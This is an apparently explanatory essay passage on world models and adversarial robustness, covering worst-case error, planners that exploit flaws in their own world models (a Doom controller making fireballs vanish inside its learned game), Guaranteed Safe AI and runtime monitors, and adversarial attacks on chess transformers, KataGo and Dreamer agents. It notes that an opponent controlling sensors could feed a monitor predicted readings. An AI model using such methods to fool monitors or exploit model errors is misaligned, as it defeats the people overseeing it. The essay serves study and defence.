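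Skill at mathematics and code can still help with physical questions, because a model that has the rules of a situation can write and run a simulation of it. In Freeciv, though, simulations improved predictions of an action's effects for only one of five models. Even a program with no bugs will predict the wrong position for a sliding glass if the model's estimate of friction is wrong.

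## Why is adversarial robustness a separate question?

A robot might estimate friction correctly on nearly every table and still drop a glass on one that somebody has waxed to make the robot fail. Most of the experiments so far measured how often a system is right when nobody is trying to make it wrong. An adversarially robust system must stay within a stated error even in the worst case that an opponent with stated powers can create.

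### Average error and largest error

Let D be the distribution of ordinary situations, A the set of situations that an opponent can bring about, and error(x) the size of a model's error in situation x. A claim of reliability concerns the average error over D, or how often the error stays small. A claim of robustness concerns the largest error anywhere in A:

Average error = E[ error(x) ], for x drawn from D

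Worst-case error = max error(x), over all x in A

A model's reliability in ordinary use can differ greatly from its reliability against an adversary. For example, a road map might show 1,000 roads, one of which crosses a bridge that no longer exists. A traveller who takes ten roads at random will come to the missing bridge about 1% of the time, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. An opponent who knows about the bridge and chooses the route can send a traveller with the same map there every time.

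The worst case is also harder to measure. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) that a random sample can estimate an average, but that finding the largest error could mean searching every possible input. Someone who checks 1,000 randomly drawn roads still has a 37% chance of never drawing the bad one.

Distribution shift falls between the two standards. If the traveller takes a job in a district with 50 of the roads, including the one with the missing bridge, the chance of coming across it on ten random roads rises to about 18%. But nobody chose the district to cause trouble, and a job in any other district would have reduced the chance to zero.

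### What the opponent may do

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard mathematical definition of adversarial robustness. It starts with an ordinary case x and lets the opponent make any change δ from a permitted set S:

E[ max error(x + δ), over all δ in S ], for x drawn from D

A robust model keeps this quantity low. The set S is the core of a threat model, which describes what an opponent knows, what it may change and by how much. On the map, for example, S might let the opponent replace one road in a random route with any of the six roads adjoining it. The table shows how much the result depends on such details.

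| Who chooses the ten roads | Chance of meeting the missing bridge |
|---|---|
| Nobody: the roads are random | 1% |
| Nobody, but all the roads are in the district with the bridge | 18% |
| An opponent who knows about the bridge and may swap one road of a random route for an adjoining one | 7% |
| An opponent who may choose any roads but doesn't know which is wrong | 1% |
| The same opponent, after 100 tries with ten new roads each time | 100% |
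| An opponent who knows about the bridge and may choose any roads | 100% |

A model can withstand one kind of attack and fail against another. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the attacker could change every pixel of a picture by a small amount. A network that withstands all such changes may still fail if someone rotates the picture or covers part of it.

Test results also depend on how well the attacker searches. Uesato and colleagues explain that a test with one attacker shows only that the worst-case error is at least as large as the error that attacker found. One defence for image classifiers seemed to keep 75% accuracy under attack, but they cut that to below 10% with a better search method.

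Training a model against the worst case can make it less accurate in ordinary cases. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes an intermediate standard, under which a model has to withstand most of the permitted changes but not all of them. This is reasonable for accidental disturbances, such as camera noise, but less reassuring when someone chooses the disturbance. For example, if a route has ten roads and each can be swapped for any of six neighbours, there are 60 possible swaps. If only one leads to the missing bridge, the route passes a standard that ignores the worst 5% of swaps, even though an opponent would choose that one.

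### Reliable without being robust, and the reverse

A system can have exactly the right transition function and still fail because it is wrong about the present state. A glass that starts sliding at speed v travels a distance of

v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction and g is gravity. On ordinary wood with a friction of 0.2, a glass pushed at half a metre per second slides about 6 cm, which is safe if there are 15 cm of table left. If someone has waxed the table and lowered the friction to 0.05, the glass slides 25 cm and falls off. The robot's physics is correct, but its camera shows ordinary wood. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give an example from chemistry. Even a perfect model of physics couldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

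A system can also be ignorant only of states that rarely occur by chance. Suppose a gentle nudge topples a cup only if a door slams at the same moment, which happens once in 10,000 nudges. A robot that has never learned about doors predicts the outcome correctly 99.99% of the time, but someone who slams the door at every nudge can make it wrong every time. The theorem that competent general agents contain world models doesn't rule out this kind of gap, because an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still treat rare transitions as impossible.

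A system can also be robust at a task without a world model. A robot that refuses to touch glasses will never knock one over, whatever an opponent does to the table, and it needs no model of glasses to do this. Robustness is evidence of a world model only when the right answer changes with the situation. For example, if someone asked the same robot where a pushed glass would stop, a fixed answer would nearly always be wrong.

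### Does a causal model make an agent robust?

A serious objection to separating adversarial robustness from the reliability of world models is that a robust agent is simply one with a good causal model. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. They also proved the converse, that a perfect causal model is enough to work out the best decision under any intervention, and that small errors in the model cause only proportionally small regret. They list adversarial inputs among the changes that interventions can represent.

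The theorem shows that one kind of robustness requires a causal model. Low regret under every intervention is already a worst-case standard, since an agent fails it by doing badly under any one of them. Richens and Everitt also exclude tasks in which the same decision is best in every environment, so the robot that never touches a glass is not a counterexample.

The converse helps less against an opponent, because it assumes that the agent knows which intervention has occurred. In the earlier insurance example, glasses near a table's edge normally break 7.6% of the time, but 22% of the time if a cleaner moves every glass there. An insurer with a perfect causal model knows both figures and will refuse cover if it hears about the cleaner. If the homeowner hides the cleaner's visit, the insurer sees a glass near the edge, applies the 7.6% figure and offers cover it would otherwise have refused.

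Richens and Everitt point out that assuming a known change makes the agent's task easier. This assumption strengthens their main result, because an agent needs at least as much to cope with a hidden change as with a known one. But it makes the converse a weaker guarantee of robustness, because an agent must also detect a hidden change to withstand it, and an opponent can try to prevent that.

The theorem also doesn't cover some changes. Richens and Everitt note that interventions don't naturally represent the addition of new variables to the environment, or selection bias. Selection bias arises, for example, if only homes with toddlers apply for insurance. In those homes, 40% of the glasses near an edge will break, although nobody has moved a glass or changed how any home works. An opponent could create the same bias by choosing which cases the system sees.

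A causal model may therefore be necessary for robustness without being sufficient. The agent also needs to know, or at least put limits on, the state of the world and what has changed. It then has to use the model well. The converse proves only that the best decision can be worked out from the model, not that the agent will find it.

### When the planner is the opponent

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that danger can come from outside adversaries or from the system's own optimizer, the procedure that searches for the best actions. A search for the best-looking plan tends to exploit errors that make plans look better than they are. Suppose the map shows a shortcut over a bridge that doesn't exist. A random traveller would rarely come across it, but a program that searches the map for the shortest route will send drivers there on every trip where it seems to save time.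 If the map had left out a real bridge instead, the program would only have chosen a longer route.

Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen in a game based on Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs from monsters across a room, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). As in their car-racing experiment, they trained a network on recordings of random play to predict the next compressed frame, but this network also predicted whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller entirely inside this learned version of the game.

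In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither method works in the real game. The controller also had more information than an adversary usually would, because it received the predictive network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory.

To make such tricks harder to find, they raised the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it samples from its predicted futures. The table gives average scores.

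| Temperature | Score inside the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived for almost the full minute inside the model but less than six seconds in the real game, which is no better than random play. This result isn't clear evidence of exploitation, because at that setting the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. The fireball tricks are better evidence, because there the agent's own movements caused the error.

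More randomness made the model's errors harder for the agent to exploit, but it didn't correct them. The model still couldn't keep track of the number of monsters, for example. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model it had trained in. At 1.30, the learned game became too hard to learn much from, and the agent's score in the real game fell.

Newer planners have the same problem. An optimizer can arrange coloured blocks into a mosaic that looks nothing like a cat but that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ask whether plans made with a latent world model, which predicts internal vectors instead of pictures, can be adversarial in the same way. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't.

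A common planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, draws 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Most earlier tests measured only whether a planner succeeded when it could replan along the way. Tian and colleagues instead carried out the planner's current plan after every round of a single search. On a task that requires getting through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance from the goal kept falling over the 30 rounds, even while the plans were getting worse. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round.

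This happens because, as with the missing bridge, the model rates some plans too favourably, and a longer search has more chances to find them. Tian and colleagues found the effect in three released world models, but not in every test. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost 8% or less.

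The model's own predictions were almost useless for spotting the bad plans. On the wall task, predicted cost separated plans that failed from plans that worked with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keeping every action within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on the wall task from 52% to 37%, but the share stayed at 16% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In the cube task, the individual actions were ordinary, and only their combination caused the model's prediction errors.

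Tian and colleagues got better results with a different check. They trained a small second network to look at two consecutive predicted states and estimate the total movement that would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalized plans whose actions didn't match this estimate, so a bad plan had to get past both networks. Success on the wall task rose from 39% to 76%, with hardly any extra computing time.

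On the wall task, the bad plans relied on a fault in the released training data, where some recorded positions did not match the pictures. Fine-tuning the model on corrected data raised success to 82%, so bad data caused some of the problem. The tasks are also all small simulations, and none of the models is a general-purpose system. But any system that compares many plans using an imperfect model runs the same risk of choosing a plan because the model misjudged it.

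### Can a more accurate model prevent this?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem precisely. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and V(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

V_real(π) > V_real(π′), but V_model(π′) > V_model(π)

The paper proves that when policies may change over time, only two kinds of model avoid this problem. One ranks all policies in the same order as their real-world value. The other gives every policy the same value, so it can't mislead a planner into choosing one plan over another. The paper extends the result to other large sets of policies, and shows that limiting the planner to a short list of policies doesn't always remove the problem.

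A more accurate model can therefore still be exploitable, but the definition counts harmless mistakes along with dangerous ones. Suppose one push succeeds 90% of the time and another 89%, and a model estimates 89.4% and 89.6%. The model is exploitable because it ranks the worse push higher, but choosing that push lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. The theorem doesn't establish how much a planner will lose or whether it will find the harmful errors. Two of the combinations that Tian and colleagues tested still solved every problem they had solved before. The paper that proves the theorem also gives a looser definition of exploitation and a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while still avoiding it.

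### Safety proofs that rest on a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees of safety. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves or quantifies how well the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a household robot, the specification might forbid breaking a glass, and the world model would have to predict which pushes would break one.

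Much of their case against relying on tests is about adversaries. They write that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely may become less safe if human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

A proof can cover every case in the model, but not errors in the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for these. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will stay safe in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

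(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 10, this is 99%, which matches the random traveller's chance of avoiding the missing bridge. If an opponent sets the route, the chance of an error at each step is no longer 0.001, and the traveller has no chance of avoiding the bridge. The safety argument therefore needs an ε that holds for any steps an opponent can bring about, which a reliability test on ordinary cases doesn't provide.

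The same value has to hold for the steps the system's own planner selects. A planner that searches millions of plans for one that passes the verifier may find a safe plan, or one that passes because the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications, where a measure of harm that works in normal situations can fail once a system optimizes against it.

They propose to handle uncertainty by making the world model cautious. For human behaviour, the model could list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier would have to check each possibility. The list then acts as a threat model, and a plan must be safe even in the worst case on it. For the sliding glass, the model might specify only that friction is between 0.1 and 0.6. The glass then slides at most 13 cm, so the push is safe with 15 cm of table left. If wax lowers the friction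 to 0.05, which is outside the range, the guarantee no longer applies. If the range included a table with no friction at all, the only plan that could pass would be to leave the glass alone.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur. He is especially sceptical of a related proposal to prove that synthesized DNA is safe for humans, which he says would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

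*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model has to be correct, not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. The paper also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a cautious backup system that takes over when they differ. Unlike the planners tested by Tian and colleagues, such a monitor receives real observations as the plan unfolds. But it has to detect the difference before the glass leaves the table, and an opponent who controls the sensors could feed it the readings that the model predicts.

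Hatfield-Dodds and the defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI agree more than they appear to. Building a cautious world model requires listing what an opponent might do, which is the threat modelling he recommends. They disagree mainly about whether a proof adds enough to justify the effort, and the answer depends on how complete that list can be. Nobody knows how to write a complete list for a kitchen, but a computer program's possible inputs and the rules for processing them are already explicit.

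The main funder of this work, the British government research agency ARIA, has moved in that direction. Dalrymple led its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) allowed estimates that become correct only with unlimited computation, provided they incorporated adversarial training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that the programme would concentrate on tools for mathematical proof. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, because power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure now use internet connections that are open to attack.

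Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 it thought countries were less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers", and had made cybersecurity its initial focus. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs behind such software still depend on what the model of the computer includes, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

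## What happens when an opponent searches for gaps without breaking the rules?

An opponent can defeat a system without attacking its hardware or breaking the rules. Board games are good for studying this because a program can settle whether each move is legal.

### Forcing an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess models this way. They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, to continue lists of moves such as "e2e4", which moves the piece on e2 to e4. In the simplest version of the training, the network saw only the moves, not the board or the rules.

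They call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal history in which the game isn't over:

m(s) ∈ W(s), for every legal history s where W(s) is not empty

Here W(s) is the set of legal next moves and m(s) is the move the model outputs. This standard is weaker than the one in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper, which requires a network to accept all the legal moves. A sound model only has to output one legal move, but it must do so every time, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

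Balogh and Jelasity looked for counterexamples by having several programs play White against each model. Each program played 1,000 games, starting from different ten-move openings taken from the model's training data. White always moved legally, and won if the model's reply was illegal.

The strongest of these programs looked one move ahead. For each of its legal moves, it found the highest probability the model would give to any illegal reply, then played the move that made this probability greatest. It needed the model's output probabilities but not its weights. The weaker programs included one that moved at random and one that used the detour method, which plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability.

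### Rare errors that an opponent can find

The models with the most training data moved legally 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. If their errors were independent, they would rarely make one in a whole game. The table compares that prediction with the strongest opponent's results against three models trained on random legal games.

| Games in the training data | Legal moves in ordinary games | Model's replies per game | Failures if errors were independent | Illegal move | False ending |
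|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.34% | 10 | 31% | 84.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 million | 99.14% | 14 | 11% | 69.5% | 30.3% |
| 10 million | 99.86% | 26 | 4% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

For the largest dataset, the games lasted about 51 moves after the opening, and the model made about 26 of them. If it had a 0.9986 chance of avoiding an error on each move, it would make at least one error in about 4% of games (1 − 0.9986²⁶). The opponent actually won 97% of the games.

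About half of those wins came from the model outputting the end-of-game marker before the game was over. That also breaks the rules, but it is different from making an illegal move. Even if we count only illegal moves, the model still failed about 12 times as often as it would if its errors were independent.

Models trained on more data lasted longer and made fewer illegal moves, but their average performance improved much faster than their worst case. Between the smallest dataset and the largest, the rate of illegal moves in ordinary games fell by a factor of 26, while the share of games in which the opponent forced an illegal move fell by only about half.

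These failures don't seem to be isolated mistakes either. The opponent assumed that the model would always output its most likely token, but it still won 96% of games when the model chose at random among its four most likely tokens. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the opponent steers games into whole regions where the model's knowledge is poor. Against the model trained on the most random games, the opponent needed about 29 seconds per game on one graphics processor.

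### Expert games hide the gaps

A model trained on 16 million human games looked much safer. Its legal-move rate was almost the same, at 99.85%, but the strongest opponent won only about 39% of games against it. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was staying in familiar positions, so they replaced the openings with random legal moves.

| Start of the game | Random opponent wins | Strongest opponent wins |
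|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training data | 11% | 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

If errors were independent, a failure would occur by move 150 in about 10% of the games that began with a familiar opening and about 7% of those that began with 60 random moves. The first column of results shows the effect of distribution shift, and the second shows how much an opponent can add to it.

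The model may also have made few illegal moves against the random opponent because it was good enough at chess to win quickly, which left it fewer chances to make one. These games lasted only about 50 moves after the opening, and the model broke no rule in 89% of them, so most must have ended in checkmate or a draw.

A different training objective had the opposite effect. Like the championship Othello games, human chess games do little to teach a network the difference between an illegal move and a legal but terrible one, so Balogh and Jelasity trained some models to spread their probability evenly over all the legal moves. This raised the rate of legal moves on human games to 99.98%, but against a random opponent the model failed in 91% of games, compared with 11% for ordinary training.

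The likely reason is the length of the games. A model with no preference for good moves rarely finishes a game, and these games lasted about 132 moves after the opening. No game in the training data was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models broke down soon after that point. A person who knows how the pieces move can still apply the rules in a longer game. Illegal moves and false endings account for only 17 of the 91 percentage points, so most of the other failures were probably outputs that weren't moves.

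This breakdown may reflect the network's design more than its grasp of chess. The network learns a separate vector for each place in the list of moves, and training never adjusted the vectors for places it didn't reach. Balogh and Jelasity repeated their experiments with a second design, LLaMA, which encodes a move's place in the list differently and can sometimes move legally after move 150. The strongest opponent still won 98% of games against the version trained on 10 million random games and 66% against the one trained on human games, mostly before move 150.

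### A correct board and an illegal move

The researchers also trained linear probes to read the board from each network's last layer. If the networks used this board to choose their moves, an opponent that made the probe misread it should have caused many illegal moves. But such an opponent won 54% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, while random play won 67%. Only 14% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so a misread board seldom explained the mistake.

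Training a network to output the board as well as its next move made the probe almost perfect, but the strongest opponent still won 98% of games. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which change to the last layer's activity would most improve the probe's answer and which would most improve the predicted move. The directions of these two changes were nearly at right angles in all 24 models.

This may not contradict the evidence from Othello-GPT, where changing the network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. The chess probes read only the last layer, and a network could have used a representation of the board in earlier layers and still have had a leftover copy in the last one.

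### What examples alone can teach

Balogh and Jelasity tested for soundness rather than complete knowledge of the rules, partly because of a result about learning that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Suppose a learner must work out how many glasses a tray may hold. The limit could be any number, or there could be no limit, and the learner sees only permitted trays. An adversary shows it trays with one glass until it guesses that the limit is one, then adds trays with two until it guesses two, and so on. A learner that never guesses the current number will be wrong if that number is the true limit, and one that eventually guesses each number will keep changing its guess for ever if there is no limit.

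Gold proved that no method of learning from valid examples alone can avoid this problem in general. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), the result applies even to simple families of rules such as those of finite automata, which the tray of glasses illustrated earlier. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that invalid examples help. For instance, a learner that also sees trays marked "too full" can rule out the possibility that the tray has no limit.

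Producing valid examples is easier than identifying the rule. Suppose a shop sells glasses only in full boxes of a fixed size, and a learner sees an order for 12. It can predict that orders for 24, 36 and 48 are also valid without knowing whether a box holds 12 glasses, 6 or fewer. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that something similar is possible for any numbered list of candidate languages, even an infinite one. After some finite number of examples, every string the learner produces is new and valid.

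The learner may achieve this by cautiously leaving out much of what is allowed, as the learner in the shop would if it never predicted an order for 18. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) describes this as a tension between validity and breadth. The chess model that learned from human games behaved somewhat like this, since it was most reliable in familiar positions.

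The positive theorem is less reassuring against an opponent, because its basic form lets the learner choose which valid string to produce. In chess, the opponent chooses the history and the model has to find a legal reply. The theorem also gives no bound on how many examples are enough, so a learner can't determine when it has made its last mistake.

Gold's limit doesn't apply directly to general language models. Their training data includes rulebooks that state what is forbidden, and developers penalize some of their wrong answers during later training. A lack of negative examples therefore can't explain why a chatbot makes an illegal chess move.

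### How KataGo lost

An opponent can also beat a system that never breaks a rule. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then tries possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

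In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and during a game they could only place stones or pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

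The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the whole ring. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, this cyclic attack won 97% of games. It still won 72% at 10 million visits, although that figure comes from only 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

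The attacker was bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the same method against several other strong Go programs.

### Three attempts at a defence

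KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon lost nearly all its games, but retraining made it effective again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences. The table also includes a result from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the effect of more search.

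| Target | Attack | Visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
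| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| New Go program with a vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. As long as it could search, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had faced. But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used for KataGo, won most of its games at 512 visits. It used a variation of the same trick with a longer ring. The defence still gave some protection, since this attacker almost always lost at 4,096 visits.

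For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group will survive, which fails on large rings. The researchers trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human strength with enough search but was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause. They think self-play may cause the weakness, because a program that only plays itself always faces an opponent that shares it.

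KataGo has since moved to transformers too. According to its website, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and its training run began switching to them in late August. The announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but give no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that the change has fixed the problem, though the new networks and their training differ from those they tested.

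### A missing rule, a misjudged position or too little search?

KataGo's software applies the rules of Go exactly, so its search correctly computes the board after each move. In reinforcement learning terms, its transition function is perfect. It lost to the cyclic attack because it misjudged who was winning. In those games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

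The gift attack also exploits a misjudgement by KataGo, even though it involves a rule. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents the capture. The network's input marks every move that this rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so too little search is part of the problem. But increasing search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, lowers the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. KataGo relies on its network's estimate of the last position in each line of search unless that line reaches the end of the game, so the search repeats the network's mistake. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

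The chess failures are harder to classify. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square, or a piece that belongs to its opponent, is clearly wrong about the position. More often, the models chose a piece that couldn't move, for example because they had to deal with a check first, or made an illegal move such as jumping over another piece. These mistakes could come from being wrong about the position or from not knowing a rule. The strongest opponent caused more of the errors that involve knowledge of the rules than weaker opponents did.

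A developer could stop all illegal moves by adding a program that rejects them, as chess software already does. That would make a chess model safer to use without improving its understanding of the game. KataGo shows that gaps can remain even when every move is legal.

### Unfamiliar positions and general models

The closest tests of general language models use positions that are unfamiliar but not chosen by an opponent. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested whether models could find the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third were well-known openings, a third were reached by playing 20 random moves, and a third had pieces placed at random, subject to a few basic rules. Each prompt described the whole board, so the models didn't have to work it out from a list of moves.

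At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash suggested illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8% of the positions after random moves and 52% of the random placements. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2%, 17% and 72%. Without the answers that hit a length limit, the last figure was still 54%.

GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more. With very little reasoning, it gave illegal moves in at least 70% of the random placements. With moderate reasoning, at most 30% of its moves on these positions can have been illegal, because its average loss was 2.99 pawns and Pleiss and colleagues scored each illegal move as a loss of 10 pawns.

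They see the rise in illegal moves as strong evidence that the models don't apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions. That is fair for the settings they tested, but the improvement with reasoning suggests that the models sometimes failed to use rules they had learned. Random placements may also be harder in themselves. For example, they may leave a king in check more often, which makes most moves illegal. None of the tested models could use tools, and all of them have newer successors.

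Tools and extra information can greatly reduce how often a model makes illegal moves. In *ChessArena* (2025), the reasoning model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves 8.7% of the time without a list of the legal moves and 0.3% of the time with one. Failure rates also depend on how a test counts failures. In some of its tests, *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) records a failure only if all ten of a model's answers for a position are invalid. An opponent needs only one bad move, but if half the answers were invalid and the errors were independent, these tests would record a failure in only about one in 1,000 positions.

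The experiments on small chess models and KataGo show that a model can have a 99.9% average or superhuman skill and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. They also show that training against known attacks may leave a model vulnerable to close variants. An attacker may not need access to the target's weights or even its probabilities, since the expert copied the cyclic attack by hand. We can't infer from these experiments how often an opponent could defeat a current general model.

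General models also have a defence that KataGo lacks, because a language model can read an explanation of an attack. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach a beginner to resist the cyclic attack, but nobody can explain it to KataGo in words. Researchers could test whether a language model that has read the explanation resists versions of the attack that the explanation doesn't cover.

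The same method could test physical predictions. An opponent would arrange ordinary glasses, trays and tables in a simulator, without changing the laws of physics, and look for arrangements where the model's prediction is furthest from the simulated outcome. This would be harder than the chess test, because there is no short list of legal moves to search. The simulator would also have to be accurate for unusual arrangements, or the search might find errors in the simulator instead of the model.

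## What happens when the inputs are attacked, and how far do defences help?

A legal chess move changes the position for both players, but an opponent can also leave the world as it is and alter what a system sees or reads about it. For example, the glass stays where it was, but the robot receives an image with slightly wrong pixels or a written description of the table with a misleading detail. In the usual threat model, the attacker can alter the camera feed but can change each pixel by only a few per cent, so a person would hardly notice.

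### How one altered image spreads

Researchers have done much of this work on Dreamer-type agents, which learn to control simulated robots from images. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts these agents share. An encoder compresses each image into a vector. The agent's internal state consists of a running memory and a guess about whatever the memory leaves uncertain. The world model makes this guess from the previous state and action before a new image arrives, and the agent then uses the image to correct it. An actor network chooses an action from the corrected state, and a critic network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from that state.

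During training, the agent runs its world model forward without any images. The actor practises in these imagined futures and the critic scores them, so most of the planning happens in advance. Once trained, the agent normally acts directly from its current state. A misleading image can therefore cause a wrong action now and corrupt the state from which the next prediction starts.

A simple equation shows when this matters. Let e be the error in the internal state, b the error that an altered image adds, and a the share of the old error that survives each step:

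eₜ = a·eₜ₋₁ + b

With a = 0.7, about 12% of the error from one altered image is left after six clean ones. If the attacker alters every image, the error builds up to b/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 times the error b that a single image adds. With a above 1, one altered image causes an error that keeps growing. In a real agent, a changes with the situation. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* reports that one small recurrent world model amplified an attack 2.26-fold.

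*Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group as *ARB4WM*, describes an attack designed around this memory. The attack changes one frame in a way meant to affect the agent's later decisions as well as its current one. The paper also describes an attack that needs access only to the part of the agent that processes images.

### Five targets inside a control agent

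*ARB4WM* tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or closing a window, and ten involved balance or movement, such as walking. Without an attack, the agents had success rates of 97% to 100% on the arm tasks and scored between 859 and 943 out of 1,000 on the balance and movement tasks.

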